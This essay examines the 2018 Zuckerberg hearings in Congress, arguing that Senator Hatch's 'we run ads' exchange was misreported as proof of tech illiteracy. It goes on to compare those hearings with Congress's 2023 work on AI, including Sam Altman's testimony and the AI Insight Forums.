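# Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 hearings in Congress and the argument that lawmakers cannot understand AI

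## The Facebook hearings of 10 and 11 April 2018

On 10 and 11 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, answered questions in the US Senate and then in the House of Representatives about what had happened to his users' data. The Senate session lasted nearly five hours, but the hearings come up in debates about artificial intelligence mainly because of one exchange, which is much better known than the rest. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook sustained a free service, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Critics of Congress treat the exchange as proof that lawmakers know too little about a technology to question its makers or regulate it. They call this tech illiteracy and extend the charge to AI.

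### Cambridge Analytica

The scandal behind the hearings concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Zuckerberg described the sequence of events in a written statement, which appears in the U.S. Senate's printed record of the first hearing, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019).

In 2007 Facebook opened its platform to outside developers. Users could share some of their friends' information with an app along with their own, so that a calendar app, for example, could show friends' birthdays. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz on this platform. About 300,000 people installed it and agreed to share their data. The app could also read data on any of their friends whose privacy settings allowed it, even if those friends had never heard of the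 quiz. In this way it reached 87 million people, or about 290 for each person who installed it.

Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this from *The Guardian* in 2015. It banned the quiz, demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certify that they had deleted the data, and considered the case closed. It did not tell the users or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the regulator that had put Facebook under a privacy order in 2011. In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica might still have the data. The estimated number of people affected was at first about 50 million, and it rose to 87 million the week before Zuckerberg testified.

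Zuckerberg told Senator Jerry Moran that "the system basically worked as it was designed," and added that the design had been a bad one. Facebook had announced a change in 2014, after which an app could see a friend's information only if the friend had authorised the app too. Because nobody had broken into the system, a senator who wanted to press Zuckerberg needed some understanding of app permissions, what counts as consent, and the terms of the 2011 order. Moran showed this understanding when he asked how the consent of 300,000 people could cover 87 million when the order required users' "affirmative consent" before Facebook shared their information.

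### How the hearings worked

The Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees sat together, 44 members in all. Chuck Grassley, who chaired, announced at the start that each member would have five minutes for questions and answers combined, with no second round. The chairs would enforce the limit, and members could send further questions in writing.

These rules favour the witness. A long answer uses up the questioner's time, and an offer to "have my team follow up" carries little risk because the senator will not get another turn that day. When Zuckerberg offered to explain the developer platform, which was at issue, Senator Richard Durbin had three minutes left and asked him to do it for the record instead. Senator Roy Blunt dropped a question about device tracking "based on everybody else's time." Turns went by seniority, alternating between parties and committees, so a line of questioning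 continued only if a later senator chose to use their five minutes on it. This mostly did not happen, though Edward Markey did take up Richard Blumenthal's question about whether the law should require users to opt in.

The House hearing the next morning involved only one committee, but even more members were waiting to ask questions. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Facebook* (2018), a preliminary transcript, lists 54 members present, and the chairman, Greg Walden, hoped to get through all of them before votes on the House floor. Walden opened by asking whether Facebook was a social platform, a data company, an advertising company, a media company or a common carrier. He also asked whether "edge providers", the sites and apps that run on top of the internet, had grown to the point of needing federal supervision.

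Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, was more partisan than anyone who gave an opening statement in the Senate. He blamed Republicans for eliminating privacy protections at the Federal Communications Commission the year before. He also described a cycle in which reporters expose a misuse of data, the company apologises, Congress holds a hearing, "and then nothing happens." Pallone said that Facebook and many other companies used personal information to target advertising, so he plainly understood the practice. He criticised Congress for failing to act rather than for failing to understand.

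### The first ten senators

Selected clips can make the Senate hearing look foolish or impressive. A fairer test is to take the first ten senators who questioned Zuckerberg, in order. Seniority set the order, so this sample leans towards committee leaders and long-serving members, the people usually accused of not understanding technology. Here, a question contains a factual mistake if it depends on a false belief about Facebook or the internet. Hatch, who was fifth, is discussed separately. The other nine asked the following questions.

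| Senator | Main questions | Factual mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Grassley | Had other developers passed on user data improperly? How often had Facebook audited its deletion? | No |
| Nelson | Would users have to pay to keep their data out of advertising? Why did Facebook not tell the 87 million? | No; the first question came from a television remark by Facebook's chief operating officer |
| Thune | Why believe this apology after 14 years of them? Where does hate speech begin? | No |
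| Feinstein | What was Facebook doing about foreign interference in elections? Why had it not banned Cambridge Analytica in 2015? | No |
| Cantwell | Had Palantir, a data-analysis company, taught Cambridge Analytica its methods? Had Facebook staff worked with the consultancy on the Trump campaign? | None that the questions depended on |
| Wicker | Did Facebook collect call and text histories from Android phones? Did it track people after they logged off? | No |
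| Leahy | Were certain divisive pages Russian? Why had a call for a Muslim journalist's death in Myanmar stayed up? | No |
| Graham | Who was Facebook's biggest competitor? Was it a monopoly? | No |
| Klobuchar | In which states did the 87 million live? Should companies report a breach within 72 hours? | No |

Maria Cantwell came closest to a mistake. Her questions about Palantir relied on press reports, and she linked Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department data-mining programme, to "John Ashcroft and others", although Ashcroft ran the Justice Department. The history was imprecise and her turn rambled, but her questions did not depend on that link.

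This test is lenient, since a question can be free of error and still be shallow, and it covers only nine senators. Even so, Zuckerberg showed gaps in knowledge more often than the senators did in this part of the hearing. Roger Wicker asked him to confirm reports that Facebook could track users' browsing after they had logged off. Zuckerberg said it "would probably be better to have my team follow up afterwards." "So you do not know?" Wicker asked. Zuckerberg mentioned cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser, and promised a precise answer later.

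That answer, which the U.S. Senate printed next to the exchange, amounts to yes. When someone opens a page with a Facebook Like button, Facebook's servers automatically log the visit, and the company can use the log to personalise the user's experience "whether or not they are logged out." Facebook said it would not use the information to target ads unless the user's settings allowed that. It added that the Senate Commerce Committee's own website shared visitors' data with Google. Wicker had asked a technically sound question about the company's core business, and Zuckerberg could not or would not answer it at the hearing.

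### The weaker questions, and some better ones

Several questions from later in the day look worse in print. Brian Schatz asked, "If I am e-mailing within WhatsApp, does that ever inform your advertisers?" "E-mailing" was the wrong word for a messaging service, but the question made sense. Zuckerberg answered that WhatsApp encrypts messages and Facebook cannot see their content. Schatz replied that this was not what he had asked. He wanted to know whether the two systems might pass information to each other without any human reading it. Zuckerberg told him that a message about the film *Black Panther* would not produce an ad for it. Schatz then asked about a legal proposal by the Yale professor Jack Balkin, under which technology companies would owe their users duties of trust like those of doctors and lawyers.

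Deb Fischer's mistake was more substantial. She had seen reports that Facebook collected 96 categories of data on each of its two billion users. She multiplied the two numbers to get 192 billion "data points" and asked how many of these the company stored. Facebook later traced the claim to a *Washington Post* article about 98 characteristics that advertisers could use to choose an audience. Fischer had mistaken these advertising options for data that Facebook held on every user. Her underlying question about how much Facebook stores was a good one, but the company's written reply gave no figure.

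Dean Heller made probably the clearest error of the day when he told Zuckerberg, referring to users' data, that "you do not even know how it is used after you sell it." Hours earlier, Zuckerberg had explained to John Cornyn that advertisers say whom they want to reach and Facebook places the ads itself, so advertisers never receive the data. Cornyn's remark, "Well, you clearly rent it," summarized the arrangement more neatly than most.

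Gary Peters spoke of a news feed driven by "sophisticated logarithms", meaning algorithms, and asked whether Facebook listened through phone microphones to target ads. He acknowledged that there were technical obstacles, but said constituents kept asking him and he wanted a plain answer on the record. Zuckerberg denied it and called it a conspiracy theory. Peters then asked one of the day's few questions about AI itself. He said it can be very hard to see how a machine-learning system reached a decision, and that discriminatory decisions can compound. Zuckerberg agreed, and conceded that many of Facebook's own AI systems were already reaching decisions in ways "that people do not really understand." Peters asked what principles would guide the company's development of AI. Facebook answered in writing, naming safety, fairness, transparency and accountability.

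John Kennedy told Zuckerberg that "your user agreement sucks". He was not well prepared, and asked for several rights, such as the right to delete his data or move it to another service, that Zuckerberg said users already had. But he used his last seconds to ask whether somebody at Facebook could pull up his personal file. When Zuckerberg said "absolutely not", Kennedy corrected him, "Not would you do it, could you do it?" Zuckerberg conceded that it was technically possible, but said it would be "a massive breach."

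Blumenthal asked the best-prepared questions. Facebook's defence was that Kogan had deceived it. Blumenthal produced the terms of service that Kogan had supplied to Facebook, which gave his company permission to "sell" and "licence" users' data, and asked whether Zuckerberg had seen them. Zuckerberg had not, and said that the app review team should have caught this and that nobody on it had lost their job as a result. Tammy Baldwin established that Kogan had passed the data to others besides Cambridge Analytica, and got Zuckerberg to name one of them, a firm called Eunoia. Cory Gardner described reading a *Denver Post* article in one browser tab with Facebook open in another, and got Zuckerberg to admit that Facebook would know what he was reading if the page had a Like button. Wicker had tried and failed to get a similar answer four hours earlier.

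After about four hours, Kamala Harris listed for Zuckerberg the "critical questions for which you do not have answers", including questions about tracking users after they log off, tracking them across devices, Facebook's biggest competitor and Kogan's terms. At the close, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman and a friendlier questioner, also noted that Zuckerberg had promised to follow up on questions about Facebook's practices "that seem fairly straightforward". Thune thought it would be hard to work out solutions without the answers.

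### The written answers

Much of the real questioning therefore took place in writing. After a hearing, members send the witness written questions, called questions for the record, and Congress publishes the answers with the transcript. In a covering letter dated 29 June 2018, Facebook (2018) counted more than 2,000 of these questions from the Senate and House committees together.

Facebook's written answers did add information. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, highlighted the company's tracking of mouse movements and text message logs, its account of how the News Feed ranks posts, and its use of a security app called Onavo. Time and staff also allowed a fuller reply to Blunt. At the hearing, Zuckerberg had not been sure whether Facebook tracked a user's other devices. In writing, the company said it linked information across devices and listed what it collected from them: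 battery level, the names of apps and files, Bluetooth signals, nearby Wi-Fi points and cell towers, and in some cases details of other devices on the same network.

According to Benton's *Facebook releases 500 pages of damage control in response to Senators' questions*, a digest from a communications-policy institute, much of the material in Facebook's written answers was not new, and Facebook referred lawmakers to earlier answers in 224 places. Patrick Leahy asked whether Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had broken Facebook's rules by collecting data on its supporters' friends. NDTV reported that the company replied only that both parties' campaigns had had the same tools. Grassley asked how many times Facebook had audited a developer to make sure that improperly transferred data had been deleted. Facebook gave him figures for cease-and-desist letters (over 1,150 since 2006) and for apps restricted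 or removed in 2017 (about 370,000), but no number of audits. Sandy Parakilas, who had led Facebook's enforcement of data rules for developers in 2011 and 2012, told Blumenthal in a letter that he could not recall a single audit that inspected a developer's stored data.

Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook would submit proposed regulations, and Zuckerberg said yes. Facebook's later written reply proposed none, but said the company was "generally not opposed to regulation" and would be happy to comment on any legislation that others proposed. Facebook gave the same paragraph to Blumenthal, who had asked for support on privacy legislation, and to Markey, who had asked about a privacy law for children.

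## Senator Hatch's question and how it was reported

Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Utah Republican, was the fifth senator to question Zuckerberg. The famous part of his turn lasted about 12 seconds. He had already spoken more than 300 words before it began, mostly about the bargain by which free websites make money.

### The full exchange

Hatch began by comparing the hearing to one on Microsoft that he had chaired in the late 1990s. He said the Cambridge Analytica stories raised serious privacy concerns, but also touched on "the very foundation of the Internet economy". He mocked people who claimed to be "shocked, shocked" that Facebook and Google share user data with advertisers, and asked whether they had never wondered why neither company charges for access. "Nothing in life is free," he said, and people who don't pay money for something will have to give something else in return.

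According to the U.S. Senate's printed record, Hatch went on to say that websites that charge nothing "extract value in some other way", and that there is nothing wrong with this "as long as they are upfront about what they are doing." He saw the issue as one of transparency and consumer choice, and asked whether users understood what they were agreeing to or whether websites "hide the ball."

Hatch then began his questions by recalling Zuckerberg's first visit to Capitol Hill, in 2010, to the Senate Republican High-Tech Task Force, which Hatch chaired. Zuckerberg had said then that Facebook would always be free. Hatch asked whether that was still his objective, and Zuckerberg replied, "There will always be a version of Facebook that is free." Hatch asked how, in that case, he could "sustain a business model in which users do not pay for your service".

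"Senator, we run ads," said Zuckerberg.

"I see," said Hatch. "That is great."

Zuckerberg's phrase "a version" also allowed for a paid version, which Bill Nelson had already asked about, so asking how the free version would keep paying for itself was less odd at the hearing than it looks out of context.

Hatch then warned that after a controversy like this one, there was always a danger that Congress would "step in and overregulate". He asked which changes in the law would help with the problems Cambridge Analytica had revealed, and which would not. Zuckerberg said he wanted companies to explain simply what they do with data and to give people control over it. He also wanted the law to leave room for innovation in sensitive areas such as face recognition, so that American companies did not fall behind Chinese ones.

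### From the hearing to the clip

People were accusing senators of tech illiteracy before the clip of Hatch's question became the best-known example. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that people were mocking senators on social media early in the hearing. Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, wrote that the hearing reminded him of Congress questioning bank executives in 2009 about credit default swaps without understanding the answers.

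About half an hour after Hatch's turn, CNN broke away from the hearing to discuss it. According to the transcript, *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018), the reporter Dylan Byers said Zuckerberg was winning, by far most importantly because "we don't have tech literate senators." The host, Jake Tapper, said it reminded him of teaching his grandmother to use a mouse. Dana Bash, the network's chief political correspondent, added that some senators did not text or use the internet. Tapper made an exception for Maria Cantwell and Amy Klobuchar, and Byers agreed.

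None of them named Hatch. Byers said the senators should be asking, among other things, whether users "need clearer transparency and choice" about how companies share their information. Hatch had named those same two things as the real issue.

CBS News, Fox News and Daniella Diaz, a CNN reporter, all posted the same few seconds of the exchange on Twitter. CBS's caption explained in brackets that a version of Facebook would always be free, so readers could see what Hatch was following up, but it left out what he had said before that. According to TheWrap (2018), an entertainment news site, the exchange "instantly caught fire on Twitter", with jokes such as "Orrin Hatch uses MySpace." TheWrap also reported that Hatch "didn't seem to know" where the company's revenue came from.

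The question also changed as people repeated it. Feldman (2018), in *Orrin Hatch*, a post for the media news site Mediaite, attributed the words "How Does Facebook Make Money?" to the senator in the headline. The next morning the CNN host Alisyn Camerota quoted him as asking "where are you getting your funding". Hatch said neither. Someone who asks how Facebook makes money appears not to know something that most users know. Hatch asked how the company would sustain a free service, just after Zuckerberg had promised to keep it free. That could have been a request for information or a prompt, and a listener needs to hear the preceding two minutes to tell which.

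*Fortune* published *7 of the Most Awkward Moments from Mark Zuckerberg's Testimony to Congress* (Ducharme, Gajanan and Abramson, 2018) on its website at 5:51 p.m., while senators were still asking questions. *Five clueless questions United States senators asked Mark Zuckerberg* (Tait, 2018) put Hatch's question first. Tait allowed that going over the basics had some value, but thought this question was "a little too basic", since even casual users knew about the ads. The other four entries were weaker. Two came from a single exchange with Brian Schatz, and one was a senator's greeting on behalf of his 13-year-old son, which Tait admitted was not a question.

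Two pieces in *The Washington Post* gave the clip more weight. In one, under a headline saying that some senators did not understand Facebook, Callum Borchers called Hatch's question "perhaps the most glaring example" and embedded Diaz's video. Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, pointed out that neither the article nor the tweet mentioned what Hatch had said first.

Margaret Sullivan's column, which NDTV republished, concluded more broadly that legislators did not understand technology well enough "to even ask the right questions, much less fix the problem." She said the trouble was familiarity and knowledge more than age. But apart from Hatch's question, her examples were mostly about vocabulary. Nelson had paused before calling handheld devices "tablets", Chuck Grassley had struggled with the words "complex click-through consent pages", and Hatch had called the big platforms "websites".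 By 12 April, the news digest Newser's *One Question Illustrates Why Congress Can't Fix Facebook* (2018) had presented Hatch's exchange with Zuckerberg as an example of the whole problem.

Writers who agreed that the senators were ignorant disagreed about what should follow. Sullivan wanted somebody to restrain Facebook but had lost hope that Congress would. *A Bunch of Senators Just Showed They Have No Idea How Facebook Works*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that these same senators wanted to regulate the company. Hatch was also reluctant to regulate, and said so seconds after the clip ends.

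A reporter who followed Hatch's whole turn could report it differently. The Salt Lake Tribune, in his home state, ran the headline *Utah's Hatch wants privacy 'transparency' on social media, but defends Facebook's targeted ads*. The article quoted his remarks about trade-offs before his question, so the question reads as part of an argument.

### The defence of Hatch

Hatch's office replied on Twitter the same afternoon: "Of course Facebook runs ads. The real issue here is transparency." In a second tweet, it linked to his full statement and said that anyone shocked by the ads was "clearly unfamiliar with the internet economy". Feldman added this to the Mediaite post at 5:03 p.m., just over an hour and a half after the exchange, so Borchers, Sullivan and everyone else who wrote about it the next day could have seen the correction.

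Hatch's spokesman, Matt Whitlock, gave Deseret News a longer answer. He said the senator had discussed Facebook's business model and then asked a simple question to underscore the discussion, a common tactic in hearings. Reporters following on social media, he said, had seen only "the 12-second summation". Whitlock called this an example of the media "being Congress-illiterate" or, worse, of wilfully ignoring the context. He overstated his case when he said Hatch had noted that ads were a necessary part of the internet age. Hatch mentioned advertisers once and never said that ads were necessary, though that is a reasonable inference from his remarks about trade-offs.

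The conservative Washington Examiner's *CNN anchors, trolls dunk on Sen. Orrin Hatch for something that didn't actually happen* (2018) made much the same argument and collected examples of the error from Vox, TheWrap and CNN. On Wednesday morning, CNN's presenters were still playing a shortened clip and telling viewers that the senators did not know how Facebook worked. Senator Ron Johnson, a guest on the network that morning, tried to explain what Hatch had meant.

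Another defence holds even if Hatch's question was a bad one. Pressman (2018) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Make No Mistake, Mark Zuckerberg's Appearance Fanned the Flames for More Privacy Rules* that anyone who attends a few hearings learns that "dumb questions or a lack of follow-up are common occurrences." He thought the tone of the day was a better guide to what Congress would do, because members of both parties had criticised Facebook and talked about regulating it. By contrast, he wrote, many Republicans simply praised Apple at a 2013 hearing on its taxes.

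Pressman is persuasive on the first point, since a hearing is a poor test of what members know. He is less persuasive on the second, because angry hearings often lead nowhere, as Frank Pallone complained in the House the next morning. Pressman also wrote that no senator had defended Facebook, but Hatch had said there was nothing wrong with its business model as long as the company was open about it.

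The Irish Times' *Facebook is complicated. That shouldn't stop lawmakers* agreed with the critics that the questioning had rambled and that Zuckerberg had come out ahead. But Congress does not normally expect its members to be experts in what they regulate, and the article argued that a lack of political will was the larger obstacle.

### What Hatch knew

Hatch may have asked the question because he did not know how Facebook made money. He may have known and asked to make a point, or he may have wanted to give a friendly witness an easy question.

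Hatch's own words make it very hard to believe that he didn't know Facebook depended on advertising. Two minutes before his question, he had mocked other people for being surprised by it. He had also heard the answer before. In March 2011 he interviewed Zuckerberg on stage at Brigham Young University in Utah, in front of 10,693 people. According to *Zuckerberg In Zion*, an audience member's account in Search Engine Land, Hatch asked whether ads might "take away from Facebook's coolness". Zuckerberg gave a longer version of the answer he would give in 2018, saying that everyone liked the service being free and that ads were "the way you can use the service without paying for it."

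Hatch may not have thought of the 2011 question himself. According to BYU News' *Facebook's Zuckerberg at BYU*, he chose from about 450 questions that people had submitted on the university's Facebook page. But he was sitting next to Zuckerberg when Zuckerberg answered it.

There is some doubt about how well Hatch understood the subject. As Bash said on CNN, a senator whose staff have prepared him does not necessarily understand the subject, and Hatch may have been reading out someone else's text. His written questions to Facebook, such as how limits on targeted advertising would change its business model, show a good grasp of that topic. They are weak evidence of his own understanding, though, because he submitted them after the clip had spread and his staff may well have drafted them.

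Hatch did make a mistake when he said that Facebook shares user data with advertisers, but Borchers, Sullivan and Tait all passed over it. Dean Heller made much the same mistake later in the day. Zuckerberg had spent some time on this "misconception" at the 2011 event. In 2018 Hatch asked about it in writing, and Facebook replied that an advertiser might learn that 2,436 women aged 25 to 34 in Maryland had seen an ad, but would not get their names without permission. This mistake would have been better evidence that Hatch's knowledge was shallow than his question about ads.

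The order of Hatch's remarks fits the idea that he was making a point. He set out the trade-off, got Zuckerberg to repeat the promise of a free service, asked what paid for it, and then warned against overregulation. Roger Wicker, who spoke two turns later, seems to have heard it this way, since he opened by agreeing with Hatch's advice on regulation. But a lawyer who asks a witness to confirm something obvious usually goes on to use the answer, whereas Hatch said "That is great" and left the audience to make the connection.

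There is also good evidence that Hatch was a friendly questioner. Adweek's *Facebook Executives, Including Zuckerberg, Visit Capitol Hill* described the trip on which the two men met as part of an effort to fend off legislation on privacy and online advertising. Before the 2011 event at BYU, Hatch told St. George News (2011) that Zuckerberg was a good friend. Deseret News reported at the time that the questions he read out on stage "carefully tiptoed around" Facebook's legal battles. Hatch was seeking re-election, and Adweek's *Facing Tough Reelection, Senator Hatch Turns to Zuckerberg* interpreted the invitation as a bid for young voters. He already had a settled view of regulation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Hatch, Zuckerberg Talk Innovation, Field Questions At BYU* (2011) quoted him saying at the event that "the best thing Congress can do is keep out of the way."

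In his written questions in 2018, Hatch said he was "a bit perplexed" that Facebook had attracted so much criticism when other websites made money the same way. But he also asked why Facebook had kept "such a convoluted privacy policy", and whether it would use its new checks on political advertisers to discriminate against certain viewpoints.

Hatch's question probably both made a point and helped Zuckerberg. Hatch wanted it said at the hearing that free services depend on advertising and that Congress should be careful with them, and Zuckerberg was happy to give the answer. The transcript shows that Hatch knew about the ads, but not how much else he understood or whether he meant to help Zuckerberg.

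Still, Hatch used his only turn to draw out a fact that everyone knew and then a policy statement that Facebook would have been glad to make anyway. Critics have much better grounds for saying that he was too easy on the company than for saying that he did not know how it made money.

### The clip's afterlife

The correction made little difference. On 19 April, nine days after the hearing, an editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer argued that many "graying members of Congress" were unprepared to regulate Facebook. As evidence, it said that Hatch, "who is 84", had asked how Facebook made money, and that Lindsey Graham had asked whether Twitter was "the same as what you do". Graham had been trying to establish whether Facebook was a monopoly, which the editorial also left out.

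A later list of lawmakers' technology blunders includes Gizmodo's *Sen. Orrin Hatch legitimately does not understand how social media makes money*. The entry omits everything Hatch said before he recalled the promise of a free service. Unlike most versions, it continues past the punchline to his warning about overregulation and objects to that too, arguing that Facebook plainly needed regulating. This second objection is a disagreement with Hatch's view and does not depend on his having been ignorant.

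By 2021, people routinely compared new gaffes by lawmakers to Hatch's exchange with Zuckerberg. At a Senate hearing that September on children's safety online, Richard Blumenthal asked Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, "Will you commit to ending finsta?" Davis explained that "finsta" was not a Facebook product but slang for a second, more private Instagram account. The clip spread widely, and Blumenthal became the latest example of an out-of-touch Congress, although he had been the best-prepared senator at Zuckerberg's 2018 hearing.

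Michigan Public's *What Sen. Blumenthal's 'finsta' flub says about Congress' grasp of Big Tech* (2021), an NPR article, reports that earlier in the hearing Blumenthal had correctly described finstas as "kids' secret, second accounts", often meant to avoid parents' oversight. He knew what the word meant but still asked his question badly. After Davis explained that it was slang for a type of account, he asked whether Facebook would end that type of account, and complained that her reply was not an answer.

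The article quoted two opposing views. Amanda Litman, who recruits young candidates for office, said that people had to explain basic technology to members of Congress "over and over again". Jesse Lehrich, of the campaign group Accountable Tech, thought Blumenthal and his colleagues were "worlds ahead of where Congress was in 2018". Neither was quoted challenging the usual account of the 2018 hearing, and the article repeated it. Although it had carefully given the context of Blumenthal's remarks, it attributed the "Senator, we run ads" line to Hatch's "unfamiliarity with Facebook's business model".

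Another clip of this kind came from a House hearing in March 2023, when Representative Richard Hudson asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the app accessed a user's home Wi-Fi network. Chew was puzzled, since any app on a phone connected to Wi-Fi uses the network to reach the internet. Hudson then asked whether TikTok could reach other devices on the same network. Chew said he didn't think so and offered to check. Hudson's first question was clumsy, but the follow-up was a sensible security question. Facebook had told Roy Blunt in 2018 that it sometimes collected details of other devices on a user's network.

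## The comparison with Congress's work on AI in 2023

On 16 May 2023, five years after Zuckerberg's hearings, Sam Altman testified before Congress for the first time. Altman ran OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier. He appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI. At least five of the senators who questioned them had also questioned Zuckerberg in 2018: Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, John Kennedy, Amy Klobuchar and Richard Blumenthal, who now chaired the subcommittee.

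### The Altman hearing

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript on the website Tech Policy Press, each senator then had seven minutes, two more than in 2018, and some got a second round. This gave them more time to press a witness. When Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring an AI model under regulation, Altman, like Zuckerberg before him, offered to follow up with the senator's office. Ossoff told him to "opine" anyway, and Altman named manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents.

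Other questions were just as substantial. Christopher Coons asked whether giving a model written principles, a method called constitutional AI, would work better than having people label examples of harmful content. Mazie Hirono asked Altman what counted as a harmful request, and whether a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest would qualify. Marcus told her she had identified "the central scientific issue", because nobody knew how to build a system that understands harm in general.

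Senators also made mistakes, at least one of them as serious as any in 2018. Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply, and Marcus had to point out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described a recent open letter as a call to halt all AI development for six months. Marcus, who had signed the letter, explained that it covered only systems more advanced than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model. Durbin guessed that CERN, which is a European particle physics laboratory, was the "International Arbiter of nuclear research".

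Some senators were frank about how much they had to learn. Hawley called his questions "an attempt to get my head around" what language models could do and then cited a research paper on using them to predict public opinion. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that "many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence", and that this might not stop Congress from regulating it badly. He asked each of them for two or three reforms, in plain English.

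Cory Booker asked a version of Hatch's question. He wanted to know whether OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit and capped its investors' returns, would "ever do ads or something like that" to pay them. "I wouldn't say never," Altman answered, though he preferred subscriptions. Earlier in the hearing he had told Hawley that OpenAI would not have a business model based on ads, so Booker's simple question got him to qualify an important claim. Digiday, which covers the marketing industry, reported the exchange as news about the company's plans. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in ChatGPT.

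### Tone and knowledge

Most reporters who compared the hearing with those of 2018 focused on tone. VentureBeat wrote that senators had not grilled Altman as they had Zuckerberg. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* quoted *Washington Post* reporter Cristiano Lima, who found the hearing "much less combative" than the first appearances of Zuckerberg and three other technology executives. MediaWell, a digest from the Social Science Research Council, also noted the warmer welcome but reported "meaningful discussion" of AI's harms.

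Some reasons for the senators' friendliness toward Altman had nothing to do with what they knew. Fung (2023) pointed out in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* that Altman had asked for regulation, and that he testified before his company had suffered any high-profile mishap. Time noted that by the time Zuckerberg first testified, Facebook was more than a decade old and Russian intelligence agencies had already exploited it.

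A friendlier hearing can be a worse one. The evening before he testified, Altman demonstrated ChatGPT at a dinner for about 60 House members. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Fung that the head of a company facing regulation had been allowed to "present a magic show to the regulators". In 2018, Blumenthal was the best-prepared questioner and also one of the toughest.

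Fewer reports assessed how much the lawmakers knew. Axios wrote that they "showcased an understanding of AI dangers", and listed disinformation, harm to marginalised groups and the concentration of power in a few companies. A news report in the Deccan Herald credited the senators with "a budding understanding of the technology" and also described them as a friendly audience. Axios's claim is narrower and easier to defend, because a senator can know what a technology might do to voters or workers without knowing how it works. Knowing its effects may also matter more for writing laws. But Axios reported Blumenthal's fears about jobs without mentioning that he had misread Altman's warning about human survival, which was surely the largest danger anyone raised that day.

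Fung reported one apparent failure of understanding, writing that Kennedy had grown frustrated with a nuanced answer from Montgomery that the senator could not comprehend. The transcript supports a more favorable view of Kennedy. Montgomery had begun with "transparency and explainability", and Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency. She replied with a list that ended in "technology, governance, organizational governance rules". Kennedy then told Marcus, "please don't just use concepts," which was a fair complaint.

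The senators mostly looked back harshly on their record on social media. Blumenthal said, "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." Durbin regretted the decision to shield online platforms from liability while the industry was young, and did not want to "repeat that mistake again". Graham described a mother who could not sue after an app ignored her complaints about the bullying that led to her child's death.

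These were mainly regrets about failing to act. Coons came closest to blaming a lack of understanding when he said Congress had struggled even "to understand the underlying technology". But he was talking about a bill to open the platforms' algorithms to researchers, so he may have had the companies' secrecy in mind as much as his colleagues' ignorance.

Axios had warned that lawmakers might turn on Altman, as they eventually had on Zuckerberg. When Altman next testified in Congress, two years later, Fortune (2025) still described lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". The subject had changed from the risks of AI to competition with China, and Altman now warned against regulation that would slow American companies down.

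### Two reminders of 2018

Reporters in May remembered the 2018 hearing as an ordeal for Zuckerberg, but five weeks later Jalonick (2023) described it as an embarrassment for senators. Her Associated Press report, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*, covered a speech in which Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced plans for AI legislation. She wrote that senators "aren't known for their mastery of high-tech" and that people had mocked them for asking Zuckerberg simple questions about how his platform worked. She called the occasion "a 2018 hearing on Russian interference". Some senators did ask about Russia, but the main subject was Cambridge Analytica. By 2023, people evidently remembered the senators' reputation better than the subject of the hearing.

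*Fortune* republished the report under a headline that described Schumer as "admitting Congress is clueless". Schumer had said that AI was not like labour, healthcare or defence, "where Congress has a long history we can work off of", and that even experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask. "In many ways, we're starting from scratch," he concluded. He was talking mainly about a lack of precedent, but the headline presented his remarks as a confession of ignorance, much as headlines in 2018 had reworded Hatch's question.

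The second reminder came after the first of Schumer's forums in September, when the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* welcomed Congress's humility about its "limited knowledge" and added in brackets, "Who can forget 'Senator, we run ads'?" The think tank did not name Hatch or explain the line, and evidently expected readers to recognise it as proof that lawmakers knew little. But it objected to Schumer's phrase "starting from scratch", because Congress and federal agencies had already done a good deal of work on AI.

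### How the AI Insight Forums worked

Schumer had argued in June that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" could not keep up with AI. He, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young arranged three briefings for senators, one of them classified. The four then hosted nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records who attended and what they later said about the forums.

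After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses such as lending and healthcare, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part from AI companies, universities, trade unions, civil rights groups and the arms industry. The hosts did not admit the press or the public.

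Zuckerberg was among the 22 guests at the first forum, along with Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. Zuckerberg chose open-source AI, a policy his company favoured, under which anyone can download and adapt a model. More than 65 senators came, but they could not ask questions. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

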